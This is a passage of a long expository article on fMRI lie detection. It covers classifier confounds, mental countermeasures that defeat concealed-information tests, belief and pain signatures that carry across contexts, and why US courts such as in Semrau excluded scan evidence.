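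The comparison may also be confounded because the lies and the selfish choices came from different games. If everything in the deception game scored slightly higher, perhaps because the messages required more thought, lies would outscore selfish choices for a reason unrelated to lying. Comparing honest messages from the deception game with generous choices from the control game would test this, since a classifier that responded to the game itself should separate those too. The team has published the data, so anyone could run this test.

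Removing the selfishness confound lowered the AUC for lies by only 0.6 percentage points. This is surprising, because Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the original classifier's predictive power came from processes other than deception. The true loss may have been larger, since the original estimate has a standard error of about two points. Or the classifier may have used several partly redundant cues, so that removing the one for selfishness had little effect on its accuracy. Even so, two classifiers with almost the same accuracy on lies produced quite different results when people were selfish but honest. Comparing their weights would not have revealed this difference either, because the maps before and after the correction look nearly identical.

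The result also depends on when in each trial the researchers measured brain activity. Their main analysis used the response around the sender's button press. When they repeated it at a reviewer's request using the moment the options appeared, the classifier could no longer detect lies (AUC 50.6%). A reasonable explanation is that senders took as long as they liked to decide, so the button press is a better guide to when they made up their minds. But the chosen message also stayed highlighted on the screen for two to four seconds after the press. Because the oxygen response is slow, the signal might partly reflect seeing or thinking about a message already sent.

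### Which regions kept their signal

To find where the information came from, the team used a searchlight, as Feng and colleagues had, with spheres of 33 voxels. Ten clusters predicted lies. The researchers then applied the correction within each sphere and counted how many locations could still do so. These are six of the ten:

| Cluster | Locations that predicted lies | Still did after correction |
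|---|---|---|
| Left occipital cortex | 358 | 64% |
| Left superior frontal gyrus | 235 | 60% |
| Left superior anterior cingulate | 65 | 77% |
| Left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 60 | 80% |
| Left precuneus | 24 | 54% |
| Left nucleus accumbens | 4 | 100% |

Lee and colleagues report that after the correction, activity in the left occipital pole, a visual area at the back of the brain, no longer predicted lies, while activity in higher-level areas such as the superior frontal gyrus still did. A visual area could predict lies without being involved in deception if, for example, people lied more often when certain amounts of money were on the screen. The same amounts appeared in the control game, so the correction should remove that signal.

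The cluster figures make this contrast less clear. The occipital cluster as a whole kept 64% of its locations, slightly more than the superior frontal gyrus and about average for the ten clusters. The pole may have lost its signal while the rest of the cluster kept it, but then a large part of visual cortex still carried information about lying that the control game didn't account for. That would be odd if the correction had isolated deception. The survival rates are also generous, because the test for staying on the list was lenient compared with the strict test for entering it.

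Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex helps people stay honest when lying would earn them money, rather than produce lies. As Jenkins and colleagues describe it, healthy people gave away an average of $2.94 more when the selfish message would have been a lie than when they simply chose between the same payoffs. People with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex gave away only $1.05 more. A classifier could detect lies in this region because truths and lies involve different amounts of restraint.

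Some of the areas most often linked to deception are missing from the list. None of the ten clusters is in the insula, which recurs in the meta-analyses, including the one by Meier and colleagues. Nor are any in the right temporoparietal junction, which was more active for both false messages and deceptive true ones in the strategic games. *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* even found more activity in that junction for truths than for lies. The absence of a region is weak evidence in a study of 33 people, but these results make it harder to name any one area as the place to look for deception.

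### What one control game leaves open

Because the amounts of money and the receiver's role were the same in both games, the correction should remove much of the signal that comes from wanting a reward or guessing what the receiver will do. It removes less of the signal from holding back a response, the remaining process on Sip's list. A sender in the deception game may have to suppress the true statement to send the false one, which the control game doesn't require. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected signal may not be unique to deception, and mention inhibition, working memory, task switching and concern about making a good impression as possible explanations.

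Guilt is another candidate. The senders lied less often than they made selfish choices, so many of them presumably felt lying was worse. If the brain activity reflected guilt, an honest person who felt guilty about something else might resemble a liar. Zheltyakova and colleagues cite an experiment in which lies produced more activity than truths in the right temporoparietal junction only when people regarded the deception as harmful, which suggests that moral judgement can affect brain activity during lies. A control game in which people could earn money by breaking a rule, without saying anything false, would help separate guilt from lying.

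Researchers could add such games one at a time and subtract the overlap with each. With thousands of voxels, many corrections are mathematically possible. But each subtraction risks removing some real signal, and an AUC of 53.3% suggests there is little to begin with. Researchers also have to think of each confound and design a task for it. They need at least a partial theory of deception to know which honest people to test a classifier on, even if Haynes is right that the classifier can detect lies without one.

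The game also let senders choose when to lie but not how, because the experimenters wrote both messages. In the 40 choices where interests conflicted, every lie was selfish and every truth generous, and a false message was almost always an attempt to mislead. The corrected classifier could therefore be detecting either the falsehood or the intent to mislead. Applying it to the true messages meant to deceive in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* would help show which.

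No published study appears to have tested the corrected classifier on a third task. Some members of the team have continued to study deception, but *Behavioral correlates of honesty and deception* (Kayser, Bertolero and colleagues, 2025) examined the behaviour of 808 people online, not their brain activity. Without such a test, it is unknown whether the signal that survived would appear when someone denied having a playing card or stealing a ring.

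A useful third task would involve lies told for someone else's benefit. Suppose a sender could earn money for a charity by sending a false message, and gain nothing personally. If the classifier still partly tracked selfishness, it should tend to classify these lies as truthful. If it scored them as more deceptive than honest attempts to make money for oneself, selfishness could not explain the result, although guilt and effort still could.

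## What happens when people try to beat the scan

Nobody had taught the volunteers who lied about cards, thefts and money to interfere with the scan, but a real suspect might try to. A countermeasure is something a subject does on purpose to spoil a lie test, and in three fMRI experiments countermeasures made secrets harder to detect. These experiments also provide evidence about what the classifiers had been measuring, because the person and the secret stay the same while the mental strategy changes.

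### Hiding a birth date

In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) gave 12 people a concealed information test. Each person saw their own date of birth among unfamiliar dates and pretended not to know it. The researchers trained a classifier on cases in which people either had no secret date or hid one without a special strategy. It detected the secret date in all 12 people.

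The same people then hid the same date while changing how meaningful some of the dates were to them. This time the classifier detected only 4 of the 12. With so few people, the true detection rate could be from about 10% to 65%, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Eight people went from detected to undetected and none went the other way, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the strategy had no effect.

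Ganis and colleagues explained the result by relative salience, meaning how far the birth date stood out from the other dates. In this invented example, the test detects a secret if the difference is more than 4:

| | Response to the critical item | Average response to the other items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the secret | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Hiding it with a countermeasure | 8 | 6 | 2 |

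The person has the same memory and tells the same lie in both rows, but the test detects the secret only in the first row. A classifier that responded only to the lie would give the same result both times.

The lie may still have produced the same activity as before, hidden by activity that the countermeasure added in the same regions. The experiment shows that these regions respond to things other than lying, which is a failure of discriminant validity, but it can't show whether they also respond to lying.

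### A hidden number

Giorgio Ganis also worked on a larger test, reported in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019). The team analysed data from 20 people who saw the digits 3 to 8 in three conditions. At first, none of the digits was secret. The participants then learned a secret number and denied knowing it. Finally, they denied knowing it while changing how meaningful the digits were to them. They believed that an experimenter in another room was trying to work out the number from their brain images.

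The researchers looked at seven regions that in 2011 had distinguished the birth date from other dates, including the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides. Without countermeasures, the average response was 3.22 for the secret number and 0.71 for the irrelevant digits, in arbitrary units. With countermeasures, the response to the secret number fell to 2.06, while the response to the irrelevant digits rose to 0.89, which was not a statistically significant change. The difference the test depends on therefore shrank by more than half, from 2.51 to 1.17.

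Hsu and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell people hiding a number from people with no secret, using only scans made without countermeasures, and tested them on people left out of training. To calculate the share of secrets detected, they set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the cases with no secret:

| Activity the classifier used | AUC without countermeasures | AUC with them | Secrets detected without countermeasures | Secrets detected with them |
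|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each of the seven regions | 84% | 71% | 80% | 61% |
| Individual voxels in those regions | 84% | 68% | 75% | 37% |
| Voxels across the whole brain | 79% | 73% | 65% | 42% |

The AUC fell significantly in both analyses of selected regions, but not in the whole-brain analysis, which was already less accurate. These figures give little support to Hsu and colleagues' suggestion that whole-brain methods may be more robust to countermeasures. The whole-brain fall from 79% to 73% could be real, even though a study of 20 people can't distinguish it from chance. Under countermeasures, the whole-brain classifier also detected fewer secrets than the one using regional averages (42% against 61%).

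The case for whole-brain methods rests mainly on a different analysis, in which the researchers trained new classifiers on scans made with countermeasures. Classifiers that used the whole brain reached an AUC of 79%, almost the same as the 80% for a classifier trained and tested without countermeasures. Classifiers that used only the seven regions reached 63%. When the researchers added up to 200 randomly placed regions to those seven, the AUC rose to 79%, so useful information must have been spread widely across the brain.

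But to build such a classifier, an examiner would have to scan people known to be using the suspect's strategy. The classifier might also be detecting the strategy instead of the secret, since participants used a strategy only in the countermeasure condition. Detecting either could help an examiner, but only detecting the secret would show that the brain still reacts to hidden knowledge when people use countermeasures.

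All participants completed the conditions in the same order, as in 2011, so the secret number could have lost its novelty by the end. Hsu and colleagues found no decline in the response between the first and second halves of either condition in which people were hiding a number, which makes loss of novelty a less likely explanation. A study that varied the order would be more convincing, although people who had already learned a countermeasure might find it hard to stop using it.

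### When familiar faces look new

*Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns* (Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues, 2015) tested countermeasures against a classifier that detects recognition. Twenty-four men studied 200 faces, then saw them again in the scanner the next day along with 200 new ones. For the first half of the session, they said honestly whether they recognised each face. For the second half, they gave the opposite answer and shifted their attention and memory to hide which faces they knew.

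The team trained a classifier on each man's honest trials, using only the faces he had judged correctly. They left out brain areas that control movement so that the classifier couldn't rely on the button presses. Its AUC was 67% on other honest trials but 51%, no better than guessing, on the trials with countermeasures. Even for the tenth of the faces where the classifier was most confident, accuracy fell from 73% to 52%.

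The men still recognised most of the old faces in the second half (65%, allowing for the reversed answers, compared with 73% in the first). Uncapher and colleagues found a similar fall in the AUC, from 66% to 52%, among the 12 men whose memory performance had changed least.

Recognition still left a brief trace in the images taken four to six seconds after a face appeared. On those images, the classifier did slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 55%, and it tended to do best for the men with the strongest memories. The men had to recognise a face before they could decide how to hide that they knew it, so this signal probably arose before the countermeasure took effect.

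The result reversed a few seconds later in the trial. A classifier trained on the early response in honest trials had an AUC of 43% when the team applied it to images taken eight to ten seconds after a face appeared in the concealment trials. An AUC reliably below 50% means that the scans still contained a signal, but the classifier tended to mistake old faces for new ones and vice versa.

The classifier may have correctly detected remembering. If the countermeasures led the men to do more remembering when they saw new faces and less when they saw old ones, a classifier that detected remembering would produce this reversal. The pattern could then be a good signature of remembering but a poor test of whether someone has seen a particular face, because a person can remember something else while looking at a new face.

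The countermeasures also didn't remove the difference between old and new faces from the scans. A new classifier trained on the concealment trials told old faces from new with an AUC of 78%, better than the 67% for honest trials. But it may have been detecting the strategies, because the men used one for old faces and another for new ones. It performed at chance on the honest trials.

Tiredness or drift in the scanner probably didn't contribute much to the failure, even though the concealment trials always came second. Tired participants should have produced noisier scans, but old and new faces became easier to separate, as seen in the 78% result. A classifier trained to tell left-hand from right-hand responses also worked equally well in both halves, which makes a technical problem unlikely.

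### A new strategy compared with a new scenario

Kozel's group moved from a theft to a sabotage, and Feng and colleagues moved from instructed lies to chosen ones, so both changed what the lies were about. In the countermeasure experiments, the people and their secrets stayed the same. Uncapher and colleagues argue that their classifier failed at least partly because of the strategy, and not just because the task was slightly different.

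Their main evidence is that similar classifiers can survive a much larger change of scenario. Rissman, Chow and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding fMRI Signatures of Real-world Autobiographical Memory Retrieval*, had 16 students wear cameras for three weeks. About a week later, the students lay in the scanner and looked at short sequences of photographs, some from their own lives and some from other people's. The researchers applied a classifier that they had trained on a different group of 16 people, who had been looking at faces they had studied about an hour before. The table compares the two kinds of test:

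| | New scenario (Rissman and colleagues) | New strategy (Uncapher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training and test scans | Different | The same |
| What they had to recognise | Faces in training, real-life events in the test | Faces in both |
| What they were trying to do | Report their memories honestly in both | Report honestly in training, conceal in the test |
| AUC on the test scans | 75% | 51% |
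| AUC of a classifier trained on scans like the test scans | 92% | 78% |

Changing the scenario reduced the AUC from 92% to 75%, while changing the strategy reduced it to chance. This is good evidence that strategy can matter more than the subject of the memory. The comparison is imperfect because the students remembered their own lives better than Uncapher's participants remembered the faces, and stronger memories are probably easier to detect.

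People can also defeat a memory classifier without meaning to. Uncapher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rissman's team in which fully cooperative participants rated how attractive faces were instead of judging whether they recognised them, and decoding accuracy fell to near chance. The classifier seems to depend on whether people are attending to their memories. Countermeasures deliberately shift that attention, but an unfamiliar task could also shift it.

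When fMRI lie detection fails because people use countermeasures, that is weaker evidence against a shared brain signature than when it fails on a new task with cooperative people. A limp is a common sign of an injured ankle, even though some people can hide or fake one. Lying might likewise produce a common brain pattern that people can mask with effort. Conversely, a pattern might be impossible to fake but occur only when people lie about playing cards.

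None of the three experiments tested a classifier trained to separate lies from truths. Ganis's and Hsu's participants lied about the critical item both with and without countermeasures, and their classifiers were used to detect signs of hidden knowledge. Uncapher's classifier distinguished remembered faces from new ones. So it is unknown how far the 88% accuracy reported by Davatzikos and colleagues would have fallen if the students had used countermeasures. There is reason to expect some loss, because Hsu and colleagues think many kinds of mental activity could interfere with signals from the frontal regions involved.

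### Can an examiner detect a countermeasure?

Trying to beat the test might give a suspect away. Anyone who treats the critical item differently from the others must know which item it is, so evidence of such a strategy would also be evidence of hidden knowledge. Hsu and colleagues note that the strategy in the birth-date experiment was detectable from activity in a brain region that the test did not otherwise use.

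They designed their own strategy partly to avoid this problem, and it did not slow people down much. Responses averaged 554 milliseconds with countermeasures and 538 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that researchers still need to develop ways to detect or defeat countermeasures.

Researchers have studied countermeasures for longer in tests that use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes an EEG test in which slow responses at first revealed that people were using countermeasures, but participants then learned to avoid the delay. The brain signal still identified more than 80% of those with hidden knowledge, down from over 90%.

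An examiner would also need to know how often people with nothing to hide show the same signs. An innocent suspect might let their mind wander or try to stay calm by thinking about something else. Hsu's study can't show how often this would look like a countermeasure, because its participants without a secret had no strategy to use.

The volunteers had an advantage over most suspects, since the researchers told them how the test worked and how to counter it. But they needed little training. Hsu's participants practised on only 12 trials before the countermeasure condition, and Uncapher's learned their strategy while already in the scanner. A suspect with a lawyer and several weeks to prepare could practise for much longer. However, the stronger early signal in people with better memories suggests that a vivid memory of a real crime might be harder to mask than a face in a photograph.

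Some brain responses may be harder to control. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recorded EEG while telling participants how well they were hiding their knowledge (*The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*). Countermeasures weakened the response to the hidden item, but the response to the feedback still distinguished people with hidden knowledge from those without it, with an AUC of 86%. This may be because people with a secret care about the feedback even when they use countermeasures on the item.

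Another approach is to show items so quickly that people have little chance to apply a strategy. *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces* is an EEG study of this kind, in which a familiar face can break into awareness from a rapid stream of images. It cites earlier work in which people could not beat such a test with names, but notes that nobody has yet confirmed this for faces. An fMRI version would be difficult to build, because the slow blood-oxygen response would blend the moment of recognition with whatever the person did next.

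## Brain signals of belief and pain that carry across contexts

A lie detector can fail on a new task even if the brain has a common signature of belief, because lying adds an intention to deceive, some effort and usually a motive. Some lie experiments were unlikely to reveal such a signature. In the two-card game, for instance, the student believed he had both cards, so brain activity reflecting that belief would not have helped a classifier tell his lies from his truths.

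Other researchers have studied belief by asking people to judge statements honestly, then comparing their brain activity when they accept a statement with their activity when they reject one.

### Statements people accept and reject

In *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty*, Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2007) scanned 14 adults as they judged written statements to be true, false or undecidable. To look for a difference that did not depend on the topic, they used statements from seven areas: mathematics, geography, religion, ethics, word meanings, general facts and the participant's own life. Scientific American's *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture* gives some of the mathematical statements, including the true one that (2 + 6) + 8 = 16 and the false one that 62 can be evenly divided by 9. An undecidable statement would be that there are an even number of birds in Michigan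 right now.

Harris and colleagues found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, was more active when people accepted a statement than when they rejected one. Its activity dropped below baseline in both cases, but further for rejections. The pattern was similar when mathematical and ethical statements were analyzed separately, which suggests that the difference does not depend on how emotional the topic is.

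Rejecting a statement produced more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, the anterior insula on both sides, the dorsal anterior cingulate and part of the parietal lobe. Studies of lying often report activity in the same areas. An honest person who rejects a false accusation might therefore show some of the activity that researchers attribute to deception.

Harris, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, tested more strictly whether the topic matters. They scanned 15 committed Christians and 15 nonbelievers, and wrote their statements in sets of four:

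| Statement | Christians | Nonbelievers |
|---|---|---|
| The Biblical God really exists | Accept | Reject |
| The Biblical God is a myth | Reject | Accept |
| Santa Claus is a myth | Accept | Accept |
| Santa Claus really exists | Reject | Reject |

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was again more active for statements that participants accepted, in both groups and for both kinds of statement. The wording can't explain this result, because the two groups gave opposite answers to the same religious sentences. Other brain activity differed considerably between the two kinds of statement. Religious statements increased activity in the anterior cingulate, insula and other areas, while nonreligious statements increased it in areas involved in memory, such as the hippocampus.

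The result applies to people with firm views, because the researchers excluded seven volunteers whose answers in the scanner did not fit their group. The insula responded clearly to rejected statements in the first experiment, but in the second this response appeared only when the researchers relaxed their threshold.

Harris and colleagues suggest that "belief-detection" could one day substitute for lie detection. But both experiments compared only average activation. Neither trained a classifier on one topic and tested it on another, so they can't show whether the topics share a pattern of activity or only activate the same region.

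### Decoding belief from single answers

In *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*, Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013) used scans of 14 people who had judged statements like those in the 2007 experiment. They reduced each person's scans to a few components, each a set of brain areas whose activity rises and falls together, and trained classifiers on those components.

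The classifiers distinguished accepted from rejected statements with 80% to 91% accuracy, depending on the algorithm. EEG classifiers reached 86% to 93% in a separate group of people. An earlier analysis of the 2007 scans, *Performance comparison of machine learning algorithms and number of independent components* (2011), reported 84% to 92% for six algorithms.

These accuracies are high for single answers, but the researchers trained each classifier on the same person's other answers and pooled all the subject areas. A classifier tested on a statement about religion had normally trained on other statements about religion. The accuracy is evidence that accepting and rejecting statements differ within a person's brain, but much weaker evidence that they differ in the same way across topics or people.

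The way the team chose the test answers may also have inflated the accuracy. They kept only answers in runs of two or more of the same kind, then assigned them at random to training or testing. A test answer could therefore come a few seconds after a training answer with the same label. Since the oxygen response is slow, the two brain images would partly overlap, and a classifier could do well by matching images taken close together in time instead of detecting belief. The 2007 experiment made such runs common by presenting statements in groups that were mostly true or mostly false.

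This is probably only part of the explanation. The 2011 analysis also applied its method to a later scanning session, and the method stayed accurate, though that session involved the same people and the same mixture of topics.

### What else could separate "true" from "false"?

Accepted statements may simply be easier to process. In the 2007 experiment, people took an average of 3.26 seconds to accept a statement and 3.70 seconds to reject one. In the 2009 experiment, the averages were 3.70 and 3.95 seconds. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tends to fall during demanding tasks, so its larger drop for rejected statements could reflect extra mental effort.

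Harris and colleagues replied in 2007 that undecidable statements took about as long as false ones but produced different brain activity. This shows that response time is not the only influence on brain activity, but it could still contribute to the difference between accepting and rejecting a statement. In 2009 they added response time to their statistical model, but the adjustment corrected only for differences among answers of the same kind, such as between a slow rejection and a fast one. Any effect of the average difference in response time between acceptances and rejections therefore remained in the belief result.

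Answering "true" or "false" is also a way of answering "yes" or "no". In the Sternberg memory task, people say whether an item matches one they have just memorised. Harris and colleagues note that "no" answers in that task produce frontal activity similar to that for rejecting a statement, and also take longer. In the 2009 experiment, rejected statements produced more activity near the border between the left-hemisphere areas that control movement and register touch. The researchers had no ready explanation for this, but pressing the "false" button may have required a different finger.

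Later experiments separated reading a statement from pressing a button to answer it. In *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*, Bruns, Scholz and colleagues (2025) showed 27 people statements about themselves (such as "I am lazy"), someone close to them or Angela Merkel. The "yes" and "no" buttons switched sides at random, so participants could not prepare a finger movement while reading. The belief effect appeared in the same region as before, but when each kind of statement was tested separately, the effect was significant only for statements about the participants themselves. This region also responds when people think about themselves, so the finding is limited support for a belief signal that is independent of topic.

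*The truth is in there* (Gerchen, Glock and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment by the same group, used statements about facts, politics, religion, conspiracy theories and superstition. According to Bruns and colleagues, the ventromedial effect was stronger when people gave their verdict on a statement than when they were reading it. The effect may therefore reflect answering "yes" more than recognising that something is true.

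The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also responds to rewards, so it may be more active during belief because agreeing feels rewarding. The 2009 experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. In the ventral striatum, another area involved in reward, Christians had more activity when they rejected statements contrary to their faith than when they accepted Christian ones. Harris and colleagues suggest that the Christians may have enjoyed rejecting these statements. If so, rejection was the more rewarding response, yet their ventromedial prefrontal cortex was still more active for statements they believed. This argument infers a feeling from activity in one region, and the researchers admit that such inferences are unreliable.

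A better design varies belief and reward separately, as Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) did in *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, using a shell game with 70 people. The game led people to believe that a dog was in a certain place, to want it to be there, or merely to think about it being there. Thinking about a location without believing it increased activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, whether or not a reward made people want the dog to be there. Several lying experiments also found activity in this region, perhaps partly because a liar has in mind a statement he doesn't believe.

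Bruns and colleagues object that the 2007 experiment confounded belief with certainty, because it did not measure how sure people were of their "true" and "false" answers. In their own experiment, people were on average 75% certain of the statements they accepted and 70% certain of those they rejected. A brain region whose activity rose with certainty would therefore tend to respond more to accepted statements.

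*The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs* (Howlett and Paulus, 2015) separated belief from certainty by giving 14 people four possible answers to each statement: "Definitely", "Possibly", "Possibly Not" and "Not at all". No region was more active for accepted statements than for rejected ones. Parts of the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when people were certain, whether they thought the statement was true or false.

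This failure to find a belief effect is fairly weak evidence that there isn't one. More than two thirds of the acceptances were only "Possibly" responses, so the experiment mostly compared half-beliefs with rejections. The areas that responded to certainty were also roughly two to four centimetres above the peak of the belief effect in the 2009 experiment. Gerchen and colleagues measured certainty separately and still found the ventromedial effect for belief, but their strongest result was for uncertainty, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. They propose that the brain handles truth and certainty as distinct factors.

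### A pain signature in new settings

Pain is a useful comparison because researchers have tested one brain pattern for it in several new settings. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, developed the pattern by applying warmth and painful heat to the forearms of 20 people and training a model to predict their pain ratings from brain scans. The model assigned a weight to each voxel in areas that earlier research had linked to pain. They then applied the same weights to scans of 94 other people in three more experiments.

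In the first of these, 33 people received heat in a different, stronger scanner. In the second, 40 people who still felt intensely rejected after a recent romantic break-up received heat and also looked at photos of their former partner and of a friend. Looking at the ex-partner activated many of the regions that respond to pain, and people rated it about as unpleasant as the heat, so the second study was a good test of whether the pattern detected pain or just distress.

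| What the pattern had to separate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Choosing between two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and warmth, in the new scanner | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Pain and warmth, after a break-up | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Pain and seeing the ex-partner | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Seeing the ex-partner and seeing a friend | 27% | 88% | 56% |

In the last column, the researchers compared two brain images from the same person and classified the higher-scoring one as more painful (or, in the bottom row, as the ex-partner). The other columns are closer to what a lie detector has to do, because they judge each image against a fixed threshold. For the new scanner, the researchers set a new threshold using the same data they were testing, which slightly inflates the 93% figures. For the break-up data, they kept the threshold from the original 20 people, and about a quarter of the ex-partner images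 were still classified as pain.

The pattern could not reliably distinguish the ex-partner from the friend, a desirable result for a measure of physical pain. It also separated pain from rejection within individual regions that both activated, including the anterior cingulate and anterior insula.

In the last experiment, 21 people received the opioid remifentanil while researchers continued to apply heat. The pattern's response fell by 53% at the peak dose. It fell by about as much when people did not know they were getting the drug, so expecting relief can't explain the fall.

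In a study of 60 people, *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (Woo, Koban and colleagues, 2014) trained one classifier on pain and another on rejection. In people left out of training, the pain classifier distinguished pain from its control condition with 92% accuracy, and the rejection classifier distinguished rejection from its control condition with 80% accuracy, but each performed at chance on the other state.

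The 2013 pattern is not perfectly specific to pain, because it responded somewhat more to strong warmth than to mild warmth even when neither hurt. Every painful stimulus in the four experiments was heat on the left forearm. Wager and colleagues warned that pain in other parts of the body, or from other causes, might have a different signature, and that the pattern was not ready for use with patients.

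Kragel, Kano and colleagues (2018) examined a wider range of pain in *Generalizable representations of pain, cognitive control, and negative emotion in medial frontal cortex*. They pooled scans of 270 people from 18 studies, in which the pain came from heat, pressure or the internal organs. In the medial frontal cortex, they found one pattern shared by the different kinds of pain, another shared by different cognitive control tasks, and a third shared by different kinds of negative emotion. A pattern shared by several kinds of pain is better evidence of generality than success with heat alone. The study also complicates the belief results, because the pattern for negative emotion was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so a mild dislike of false statements could affect the same region as disbelief.

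### What a comparable test of belief would need

The lie experiments include some of these tests, but no single lie detector has undergone all of them. Different teams have tried a new scanner, a new kind of lie and a control game without lies, each with its own detector. Wager's group used the same set of weights throughout, so each experiment added to what they knew about one measure.

Pain is also easier to study than lying. Researchers can raise the temperature of a heat stimulus by a degree and ask how much it hurts, but there is no obvious way to make a lie stronger by a measured amount. The body has nerve cells that respond specifically to painful stimuli, and nothing comparable is known for belief or deception. The pain results show that fMRI can find a signature that generalises, but because of these differences they are only weak grounds for expecting one for belief.

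The statements from the 2009 experiment would allow a similar test. Researchers could train a classifier on the nonreligious statements, such as those about Santa Claus, and apply it unchanged to the religious ones in people left out of training. For "The Biblical God really exists", it should detect belief in the Christians and disbelief in the nonbelievers. A classifier that responded to the sentences themselves would tend to classify both groups the same way. One that only recognised "yes" answers would still pass. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to ask on some trials whether the statement was false, so that people who reject it would honestly answer "yes".

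## Why courts refused the scans

By 2010, litigants were asking American judges to admit fMRI lie detection as evidence, although no detector had passed a series of tests like the one for pain. Judges excluded the scans in the three best-known cases. Some of their reasons concerned the difference between laboratory lies and real ones, but others would apply even to a detector that worked perfectly.

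### What the companies sold

Steven Laken, who worked with Kozel on the mock-crime studies, founded Cephos in Massachusetts in 2004. The company sold fMRI lie detection, DNA analysis and private detective services. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010), Cephos advertised "independent, scientific validation that someone is telling the truth". No Lie MRI was apparently its only American competitor. Farah and her colleagues report that sellers promoted the scans for choosing employees, strengthening national security and protecting people's reputations.

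In all three court cases, the side that offered the scan wanted to show that someone was honest, so the most important error was letting a liar pass the test. When police screen suspects, they also have to worry about honest people who fail.

### The rules for scientific evidence

American courts use two main standards for scientific evidence, and the older one comes from a case about lie detection. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a defendant wanted an expert to testify about a lie detection test based on blood pressure. The theory was that truth comes spontaneously while lying takes conscious effort. The first card study relied on a similar idea, that truth is the brain's baseline. The court excluded the testimony because scientists had not generally accepted the test. The federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) explains in *Fred Schauer* that this "general acceptance" standard then spread across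 the country.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader task. They have to decide for themselves whether a method is reliable, and they normally consider four things:

- whether researchers can test the method, and have done so
- whether they have published it with peer review
- how often it makes mistakes, and whether there are standards for using it
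- whether scientists generally accept it

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 contains the reliability requirement. Most states have adopted the Daubert standard, but a significant minority still use Frye.

Evidence that passes can still fail under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

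### United States v. Semrau: three scans and two answers

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding Medicare and Medicaid by billing for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. In July 2003, for example, Medicare cut its Mississippi payment for the usual billing code from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, as Judge Jane Stranch recounts in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), his company began using a code there that paid $45. Semrau said the codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from the insurer's telephone line, so the case depended largely on what he had intended.

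Semrau's lawyer contacted Laken in late 2009. Laken agreed to scan Semrau and testify for free, and acknowledged that Cephos could profit if courts began to admit such evidence. He planned one scan about the billing codes and another about billing separately for tests of patients' involuntary movements.

| Scan | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2009, early morning | Billing codes | Not deceptive |
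| Later the same morning | Movement tests | Deceptive |
| January 12, 2010, evening | Movement tests again, with shorter questions | Not deceptive |

Laken repeated the scan because Semrau had complained that he was very tired and had struggled to read the questions. Fatigue could plausibly explain the bad result, but Semrau had also reported some fatigue after the first scan. Under cross-examination, Laken accepted that the first result, which favoured Semrau, could be inaccurate for the same reason.

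Laken also argued that a "deceptive" result meant little because the method had "a huge false positive problem", flagging 60% to 70% of honest people. He reported only a 6% chance that such a result was accurate, based on a score at which the test would clear just 6% of honest people. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the government, said this reasoning was mathematically wrong. Suppose 100 liars and 100 honest people take a test that flags all the liars and 94 of the honest people. Of the 194 people flagged, 100 are liars, so a positive result is right about 52% of the time. The 6% figure was a reason to ignore the second scan, but not evidence that Semrau was honest.

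For the third scan, Laken claimed 100% accuracy in identifying a truthful person. This figure presumably came from the sabotage study, in which the test flagged every guilty person, but there were only nine.

The instructions during the scans raise another problem. A message with each question about the charges told Semrau either to lie or to tell the truth. One question was "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" An innocent man would answer "no" when told to tell the truth and "yes" when told to lie. A guilty man who kept to his story would give the same answers, even though his "no" would be the real lie. If the analysis compared the answers given under each instruction, as the setup suggests, a scan that detected only whether someone was following an instruction to lie would clear both men.

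### What the expert conceded

Laken agreed that he could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only that Semrau had been truthful "overall". He also agreed it was "certainly possible" that Semrau had lied on some of the most important questions. He could not say how many lies a person could tell and still pass. He described a man who had failed a similar test and then confessed to lying on one of 20 questions, but one anecdote does not show how sensitive the test is.

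He also acknowledged that a scan can only show whether someone believes his answers at the time of the test. The jury had to decide what Semrau was thinking when he sent the bills. If he had known then that they were false but had since persuaded himself that he acted in good faith, he would pass even a perfect test of present belief.

The test also applied the method to a person and a situation quite unlike those in the research:

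| | Studies that Laken relied on | Semrau |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 50 | 63 |
| Time since the events | Usually short | Six to eight years |
| What the person might lie about | A staged theft or sabotage | Real billing decisions |
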